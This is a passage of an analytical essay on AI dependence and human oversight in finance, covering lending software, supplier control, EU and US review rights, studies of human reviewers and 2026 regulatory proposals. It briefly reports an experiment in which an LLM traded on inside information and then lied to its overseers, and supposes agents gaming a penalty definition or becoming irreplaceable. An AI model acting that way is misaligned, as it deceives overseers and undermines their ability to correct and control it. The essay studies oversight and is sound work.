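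When firms use AI systems from the same suppliers, the systems can act alike, which makes a crisis more likely but does not give the systems control. If a thousand systems sell the same bond, their owners can still change or replace those systems. The larger danger is that owners who want to replace a faulty system will find few independent alternatives.

### When switching off costs too much

Danielsson and Uthemann warn that financial authorities could become so dependent on AI that they cannot exercise control without it. They might then be unable to turn it off, because it would be performing vital functions. They write that, in a sense, AI "optimises to become irreplaceable", but dependence could develop even if the system had no such aim. For example, a bank that saves money by replacing its loan officers with software no longer has them to fall back on.

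Suppose a bank's lending software makes bad loans that cost the bank $10 million a year. While the bank still has loan officers who can fill in, replacing the software costs $30 million and pays for itself in three years. Once they have left, the bank would have to hire and train new ones or stop lending for months, and the cost might rise to $300 million. Recovering that would take 30 years, so managers would probably put up with the bad loans.

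Banks depended on software long before machine learning, however, and they have been able to change systems. When the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in 2018, many had trouble using their accounts for weeks, but the bank eventually got the platform working.

Regulators have also reduced their reliance on models. Before the 2008 crisis, many large banks used their own models to help calculate how much capital they needed, and some banks later failed whose reported capital had shown no problem. Danielsson and Uthemann note that authorities have since moved away from these models towards simple buffers.

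Both examples show that people can replace a particular system, but they are weaker evidence that a bank could go back to working without any such system. TSB replaced software with other software, and regulators could fall back on simpler capital measures. A bank that wanted to stop using AI to assess loans could return to an older scoring formula fairly easily, but returning to loan officers would take much longer.

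### Would institutions still serve people?

These replies assume that whatever control institutions kept, they would use it for people's benefit. Kulveit and colleagues question that assumption. People influence institutions openly by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and citizens willing to obey the law. If AI did most of the work, that need would shrink. The closest existing comparison is states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and can therefore be less responsive to their citizens.

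The argument applies directly to credit. About 60% of American economic output goes to paying for labour, and households repay most of their loans out of wages. Under a rule that caps debt payments at 40% of income, a household earning $50,000 can pay up to $20,000 a year. If AI halved the household's income, the limit would fall to $10,000. Credit would move away from households and towards whoever received the income from AI, even though the lender had kept the same rule and objective and no AI system had taken control of anything.

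Governments could respond by taxing AI profits and paying the money to households, and lenders could count those payments as income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a state that no longer needed their economic contribution. Voters would still have the legal power to remove a government, but nobody knows how much influence they would keep after losing their economic role.

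*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. This is a serious objection to the claim about the whole economy, because AI would have to replace most human work before institutions stopped needing people. It matters less for a single bank, because American lenders came to rely on mortgage software that could do only one job.

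Despite their warnings, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) expect the benefits of AI in finance to be "overwhelmingly positive" as long as the authorities recognise the threats and adapt their rules.

### Control by the owners

If only the supplier can change what a bank's lending software maximises, control has passed to the supplier, not the software. One update from the supplier could then tighten lending standards at hundreds of banks.

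States could gain control in a similar way. Danielsson and Uthemann think central banks will probably have to buy AI from outside companies. If a supplier is based abroad, its government might be able to order it to withdraw or change the service. A government could also use its own AI systems to direct credit towards favoured industries. In both cases, people would still choose the objective.

Some large AI companies are also becoming lenders, according to Pan Gongsheng, the governor of China's central bank. He told a meeting held with the IMF on 3 December 2026 that, in certain countries, these companies had borrowed rapidly and financed related small and medium-sized companies, "turning themselves into quasi-financial institutions". The quotation appears in Global Times' *China’s central bank governor says the country’s AI financing structure ‘healthy’*, which cites the central bank's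 website.

Reuters' *China's central bank to assess AI impact, keep policy supportive, governor says* summarises this as extending credit to small and medium-sized firms. That summary omits the word "related", which suggests that AI companies are financing firms in their own business networks, not small firms in general. Lianhe Zaobao's *潘功胜：中国AI企业融资较健康 须警惕海外风险外溢* also includes the word. It adds that Pan named no country, but that Bloomberg took him to be alluding to the United States, among others.

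An AI company might lend $100 million to a start-up, which then spends the money on the lender's computing services. The AI company has decided who gets credit, and the money soon comes back to it as revenue. Like a credit fund, it has not created any bank deposits. Its managers may have made the decision without using AI.

Pan's remark is therefore evidence that AI companies, rather than AI systems, have some power over credit, but it does not show how much the companies lend. He also had a reason to stress weaknesses abroad, because he was contrasting other countries' AI companies with China's, whose financing he called relatively healthy.

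On present evidence, control is more likely to pass to the owners of AI systems than to the systems themselves. AI supply is already concentrated in a few companies, and some AI companies already lend money, while no bank or central bank is known to run a system whose objective nobody can change. Both could happen, however. Kulveit and colleagues warn against considering only the people who might gain power, because owners could also hand more and more decisions to their own systems. A supplier that could no longer predict or correct its model would depend on it too.

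### Signs that delegation is turning into dependence

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes and the amount of money it spends unsupervised. These measures would show how much people had delegated, but not whether they could take the decisions back. A bank that automates 95% of its loan decisions but keeps enough trained loan officers may be less dependent on AI than one that automates 30% and has no trained officers.

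We can get closer by comparing the work that staff could do with the work that would arrive if the system failed:

fallback capacity = (trained staff × cases each can handle in a day) / cases arriving in a day.

If a bank receives 1,000 credit applications a day and has 20 officers who can each assess ten a day, its fallback capacity is 20%. After five working days without the software, it would have a backlog of 4,000 applications. It might cope by handling urgent cases first, but that would not work for a bank that had to make thousands of payments within hours.

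Other observations would help to separate delegation from dependence.

| Observation | Delegation | Dependence |
|---|---|---|
| The bank switches the system off for a planned test | Staff or a simpler system handle urgent cases | Essential lending or payments stop |
| Testers slip bad recommendations in among good ones | Staff catch most of them | Staff approve most of them |
| Managers want a different objective | They can change it and predict the main effects | Only the supplier can change it, or nobody dares to |
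| The main supplier fails | The bank has practised moving to another | The replacement relies on the same model |
| Officials need a plan in a crisis | They can work out alternatives themselves | They have only the plan that the system produced |

Supervisors could collect much of this information from banks. Danielsson and Uthemann also want them to record which AI systems each division of a bank uses, who supplied them and what data they were trained on. They consider the treasury especially important. This division manages a bank's ready cash, and some banks already use AI extensively there. If many treasuries used similar systems, they could all withdraw money from the same places within minutes, leaving people little time to intervene.

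The clearest warning would be a trend over several years in which AI made more of a bank's decisions, the bank became less able to make them without AI, and managers kept postponing the test of switching the system off. A single poor result on that test might only mean that the bank had planned badly.

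## What keeps the last word with people, and does it work?

People who depend on an AI system still have the legal right to overrule it. In the United States, the euro area and Britain, committees of people hold that right for decisions about interest rates. When a loan is refused, European law often entitles the applicant to have a person review the case, while American law entitles the applicant only to the reasons for the refusal.

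People do not always use these rights well. In studies of reviewers who could overrule an algorithm, some reviewers caught its mistakes, but others mostly introduced new ones.

### Who must decide on interest rates

Three laws cover the three central banks: the Federal Reserve Act, the ECB's statute (part of the EU treaties) and the Bank of England Act 1998.

| | Who decides | Who appoints them | What they must explain |
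|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | The FOMC, with seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks | The US president appoints the governors with the Senate's consent; the regional banks choose their presidents with the governors' approval | The Board of Governors must record the votes and the reasons, and report them to Congress |
| ECB | The Governing Council | National leaders appoint the six Executive Board members; each euro country appoints its own central bank governor | EU courts require an adequate statement of reasons |
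| Bank of England | The Monetary Policy Committee, with nine members | The government chooses eight of them and the Bank's governor chooses one | The Bank must publish the decisions and minutes, including how members voted |

Letting software set monetary policy would almost certainly require new legislation. The Federal Reserve Act allows the Board of Governors to delegate many jobs to its staff, but not those that mainly concern monetary and credit policy. If the Board cannot hand such a decision to its own economists, it would struggle to defend handing it to a program. Changing who sets the ECB's rates would require amending the EU treaties, and every member country would have to ratify the amendment.

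But none of the three laws mentions algorithms, and none would stop a committee member from voting for a program's recommended rate at every meeting. A formal promise to do so would be legally riskier. English courts can strike down a decision if a public body committed itself in advance instead of considering each case. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that the ECB must examine all the relevant facts carefully and impartially.

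It would be much harder to challenge a committee that made no such promise but met, talked for an hour and then always chose the program's figure. Members would have to write down their reasons, and "the program recommended it" would look weak in the minutes, but an LLM could draft better reasons for them. The statutes therefore protect the committees' formal authority well, but do much less to ensure that members actually make the decisions.

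In Britain, the Treasury can also give the Bank of England directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, so ministers could step in if a committee had stopped using its own judgment.

### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Lenders may still automate a loan decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the applicant explicitly agrees. When they rely on the contract or the applicant's agreement, they must let the applicant reach a person, give their side and contest the decision.

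Credit agencies long had a way around this rule. An agency could argue that it only calculated a score and that the bank made the decision. The bank could reply that it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The Court of Justice closed most of that gap on 7 December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score, and SCHUFA would not explain in detail how it had reached it. The German court handling the case had found that lenders almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. The Court of Justice ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

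The Court asked who really decides the outcome, much as Aghion and Tirole distinguish formal from real authority. But it did not say how often a lender must follow a score for its reliance to count as strong. In 2018 and 2019, American mortgage lenders approved roughly two in five of the applicants whom the software had turned down. If European lenders overrode a score that often, its supplier could plausibly argue that people were still deciding.

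The ruling also gives lenders a reason to add a person to the process just to stay outside the rule. European data protection authorities anticipated this in their guidance, which requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision and does not accept a token gesture. An outsider would still need to see the reviewer's record to tell whether the review was more than a token gesture.

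A second case, decided on 27 February 2025, concerned explanations. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested that she could not afford it. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an understandable account of which data the agency had used and how. A complicated formula would not be enough, but the agency could tell her how different data would have changed the result.

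For the car buyer in the earlier example, such an explanation might be that her probability of default was 6.9% and would have been 3.6% without the missed payment. She could then check whether she had missed the payment. An agency that claims its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the secret against the customer's rights.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further than the GDPR because it covers any assessment of a consumer that involves automated processing, even if a person signs the final decision. The consumer can ask for an explanation and a human review. Member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026, so there has been too little time to see how many borrowers use these rights or how often a review changes the decision.

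The EU's AI Act classes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and lenders must assign that oversight to staff with the training and authority to overrule or stop the system. Suppliers must also help those staff stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily.

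These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will not cover credit assessments of companies, and the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include setting interest rates.

### Reasons without a reviewer

American lenders must normally give applicants a decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a consumer who is refused is entitled to the specific main reasons, and it is not enough for the lender to say that the applicant did not reach its qualifying score. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the applicant has no general right to a second decision by a person.

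The car buyer would therefore learn that the lender refused her because of a missed payment and her debts. She might not learn that the missed payment mattered more, or that her score would have passed without it. These reasons would help her correct a wrong record but would be much less useful for challenging the model.

Bank supervisors are supposed to provide some of that challenge. On 17 April 2026 the three main federal banking agencies replaced the 2011 guidance on models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

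The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends "effective challenge" by people who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. This is a good description of what people need to have real authority over a model. Neither an expert analyst whom managers ignore nor a powerful manager who cannot follow the analysis could provide that challenge.

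The guidance has three large gaps, though. The agencies will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It also excludes generative and agentic AI because these are "novel and rapidly evolving", so it covers a gradient-boosting model that approves loans at a large bank but not an LLM agent doing the same job. The agencies tell banks to rely on their general risk management for generative and agentic systems, and KPMG's *Model risk management revised interagency guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to ask for information about these systems.

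A small bank that buys its lending model from a supplier is therefore mostly outside the guidance, though it may be among the banks least able to challenge a model. Even the larger banks may not get a supplier's code or data. The guidance suggests they compare the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, but this can reveal a bad model only after the banks have made some bad loans.

### Do people catch the machine's mistakes?

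A reviewer helps only if they correct more errors than they introduce. Suppose an officer reviews 1,000 automated loan decisions, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and mistakenly reverses 4% of the right ones.

| Wrong decisions by the software | Corrected by the officer | New mistakes by the officer | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 38 | 58 |
| 200 | 120 | 32 | 112 |

The same officer's reviews make decisions slightly worse when the software is good and much better when it is bad. A bank that looked only at the first row, where the software is good, would be tempted to stop the reviews. It would then have nobody to catch the errors if a recession or a faulty update made the software less accurate.

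The evidence from lending is mixed. In *Rise of the Machines* (2025), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams used a randomised experiment at a car lender to compare automated underwriting with underwriting by people. The automated loans earned about 10% more profit and defaulted less often, and their advantage was largest on risky and complicated loans. This counts against the common assumption that people should handle the hard cases. But *Machine + Man* (2020), by Costello, Down and Mehta, describes a field experiment in which lenders improved the results by using a slider to adjust a machine's credit recommendations. These lenders added what they knew to the machine's assessment instead of replacing it. This fits the American mortgage data, where lenders' overrides also seemed to catch some real risks.

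Loan officers can also overrule a model while the records show that they followed it. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied a European bank that paid its officers partly based on how much they lent. When an application narrowly failed, officers were more likely to change the customer's details and re-enter them until it passed, and these loans defaulted more often than their final scores implied.

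Outside lending, human reviewers often do worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges deciding whether to release defendants before trial. When they overruled an algorithm's recommendation, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in *Discretion in Hiring* (2018) that managers who more often overrode a job test's recommendations hired workers who left sooner.

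Those studies are about people who intervene too much. Dell'Acqua (2022) tested the opposite failure, intervening too little, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Recruiters given a better AI put in less effort and judged applications less accurately than those given a worse one. Aghion and Tirole's model of checking predicts the same drop in effort.

The most encouraging case is a child-abuse hotline in Pennsylvania that gave its call workers a risk score for each family. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova found that the workers were more likely to depart from a recommendation when the score behind it was wrong, even though they did not know about the fault. They could notice when a score made no sense because they had other information about the family.

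It seems to matter a lot whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks. A loan officer who has talked to the applicant about a new job may add something, but one who spends 30 seconds looking at the same ten figures the model used probably adds little. None of these studies took place in a financial crisis, when a reviewer might be most useful but would have the least time.

They also assume that the system gives its reviewers honest information. Danielsson and Uthemann cite an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues in which an LLM had instructions to make profits and obey securities law. When it received inside information, the LLM traded on it illegally and then lied to its overseers about why. A reviewer who checked only the LLM's explanation would have approved the trade. The experiment was a simulation, but it is a good reason to check the records of what an agent did as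 well as its explanation.

### What regulators argued about in 2026

In January 2026 the Treasury Committee of Britain's House of Commons accused the country's financial regulators of a "wait and see" approach to AI. It wanted the Bank of England and the FCA to run stress tests of market shocks caused by automated systems, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). It also asked the FCA to explain by the end of the year how well senior managers must understand the AI systems they oversee. This matters because managers who cannot question a system have little control over it, even if they are legally responsible for it.

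Breeden (2026) rejected the "wait and see" label in the Bank of England's reply of 1 April, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. But in a speech on 30 June, she said the existing rules were not built for autonomous agents and that relying on a person to approve everything an agent does was "unlikely to be realistic". Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, read her remarks as a possible shift after years in which the Bank had called existing rules sufficient.

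Breeden is surely right about routine approvals. Coinbase's figures put the average x402 payment at about 30 cents. If a person earning $30 an hour spent 30 seconds checking each payment, each check would cost 25 cents. For payments of that size, it makes more sense to approve a daily budget.

Her speech raises two other forms of control, both still only ideas to explore. One is to build public policy objectives into the goals of trading agents. A fund might reward its agent for

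profit − λ × (assets sold while the market is in distress),

where λ is the penalty for each dollar of such sales. With λ at 0.05, the agent would keep an asset in a crisis unless selling it saved more than five cents on the dollar. But a fund that did this alone would be the last one out when everyone else sold, so regulators would have to impose the penalty on all of them. Someone would also have to define "distress" and pick λ, and a capable agent might learn to sell just before the definition applied. I would not call this hopeless (capital rules face similar problems and still do some good), but nobody has shown that it works.

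The other idea is a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI caused a meltdown. Exchanges already halt trading after steep falls, but this switch would respond to a fault in the AI itself. A badly designed switch could make things worse. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its share markets for the rest of the day if they fell 7%. The markets hit that limit twice in the first four trading days, probably partly because investors rushed to sell before trading stopped, and the authorities suspended the rule.

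An off switch is also useless if people are too afraid of the consequences to use it. Breeden asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic functions during a disruption. She proposed this as a defence against cyberattacks, but it would help just as much with dependence on AI.

Rathi (2026), the head of the FCA, was less specific in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech given six days earlier. He wanted accountability to stay clear, with "the right human oversight", but warned that legislation "will never keep up". He promised a publication on good and poor practice later in the year. The FCA is itself exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" for monitoring markets, so it may soon face the same questions about oversight as the firms it regulates.

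### The Financial Stability Board's menu

The most detailed proposals are in the Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a draft published on 10 June. It lists six common forms of human oversight. The last column of the table gives what the evidence above suggests is the main weakness of each.

| Form | What people do | Main weakness |
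|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | Approve every decision | They may sign without reading |
| AI-in-the-loop | Use AI alerts to help them monitor | The alerts may miss what the system misses |
| Human-on-the-loop | Step in periodically or when needed | They may never see a confident mistake |
| Human-in-command | Set limits and decide how much autonomy to allow | It is hard to foresee every case |
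| Kill switch | Halt or restrict the system | It needs a fallback |
| Contestability | Hear appeals, for example against a refused loan | Many people never appeal |

The draft recommends tracking how often staff override a system and investigating cases where they always agree with it. It also says firms should reward staff for the quality of their review and have people who did not build the system monitor it. For agents that move money, it suggests requiring a second approval above a set amount and giving them no direct access to payment systems. These are sensible responses to the failures in the studies. But tracking overrides alone would not catch the European loan officers who re-entered their customers' details, because they never recorded an override.

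None of this is binding. The Financial Stability Board (2026) presented the 12 practices as a toolkit that boards should consult, and said they did not set an international standard. It also did not design them for the recent risks from the most advanced AI models.

The final version, published on 15 October, was stricter about agents. Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version calls intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear triggers for when an agent must seek a person's approval. The final version also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees". PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes its new warning that agents "do not reason like humans" and that their behaviour can change when they gain new tools or instructions.

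A manager who has watched an employee do good work for a year can reasonably trust them with a similar task. A year of good work is weaker evidence about an AI agent whose supplier updated it last night, because the agent may now behave differently.

### When a person would be too slow

Danielsson and Uthemann have a stronger objection to human approval than Breeden's. They argue that keeping a person in charge of emergency measures could make a crisis more likely, because AI investors will account for the resulting delay when deciding whether to run.

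In their model of a run, with the payoffs used earlier, an investor stays only if the chance of a crisis is below 60%. Suppose a shock would lead to a crisis 70% of the time without emergency loans from the central bank, and that the loans can prevent the crisis if they arrive in time.

| Chance that help arrives in time | Chance of a crisis | Best choice for an investor |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | Stay |
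| 10% | 63% | Run |

If officials need three hours to approve a loan and AI investors can pull out in one, the investors may run from a shock that a faster central bank could have contained. This is the argument for the automatic emergency lending described earlier, perhaps with the collateral agreed beforehand.

The logic holds if crises speed up that much, which nobody has yet seen. The failure of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 gives some idea of the pace when people make the decisions. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a day. Regulators closed the bank the next morning, and over the weekend officials agreed to protect all its deposits and set up a new lending programme for other banks. They were fast enough to stop a wider panic, but it helped that the markets were shut.

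Automatic lending has its own dangers. A trigger set at a 5% fall in share prices would have gone off during the flash crash, even though prices recovered without emergency loans. Automatic lending could also rescue investors who deserve their losses. If a central bank automatically lends $80 against a bond that normally sells for $100, and the bond turns out to be worth $70 because the company that issued it is failing, the central bank loses $10 if the borrower cannot repay. Investors who expect such loans may take bigger risks.

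How easily people can undo an action seems a better guide than speed alone to whether a machine should need approval for it. The five-second trading pause during the flash crash did little harm, and machines can safely take many steps of that kind without approval. Emergency loans are harder to take back, so a central bank could let a program lend up to a fixed sum for 24 hours, on terms its committee had set in advance, and require the committee to vote before the lending continued. Investors would get a quick response, and officials would have a day to find out whether the program had started lending for a good reason.
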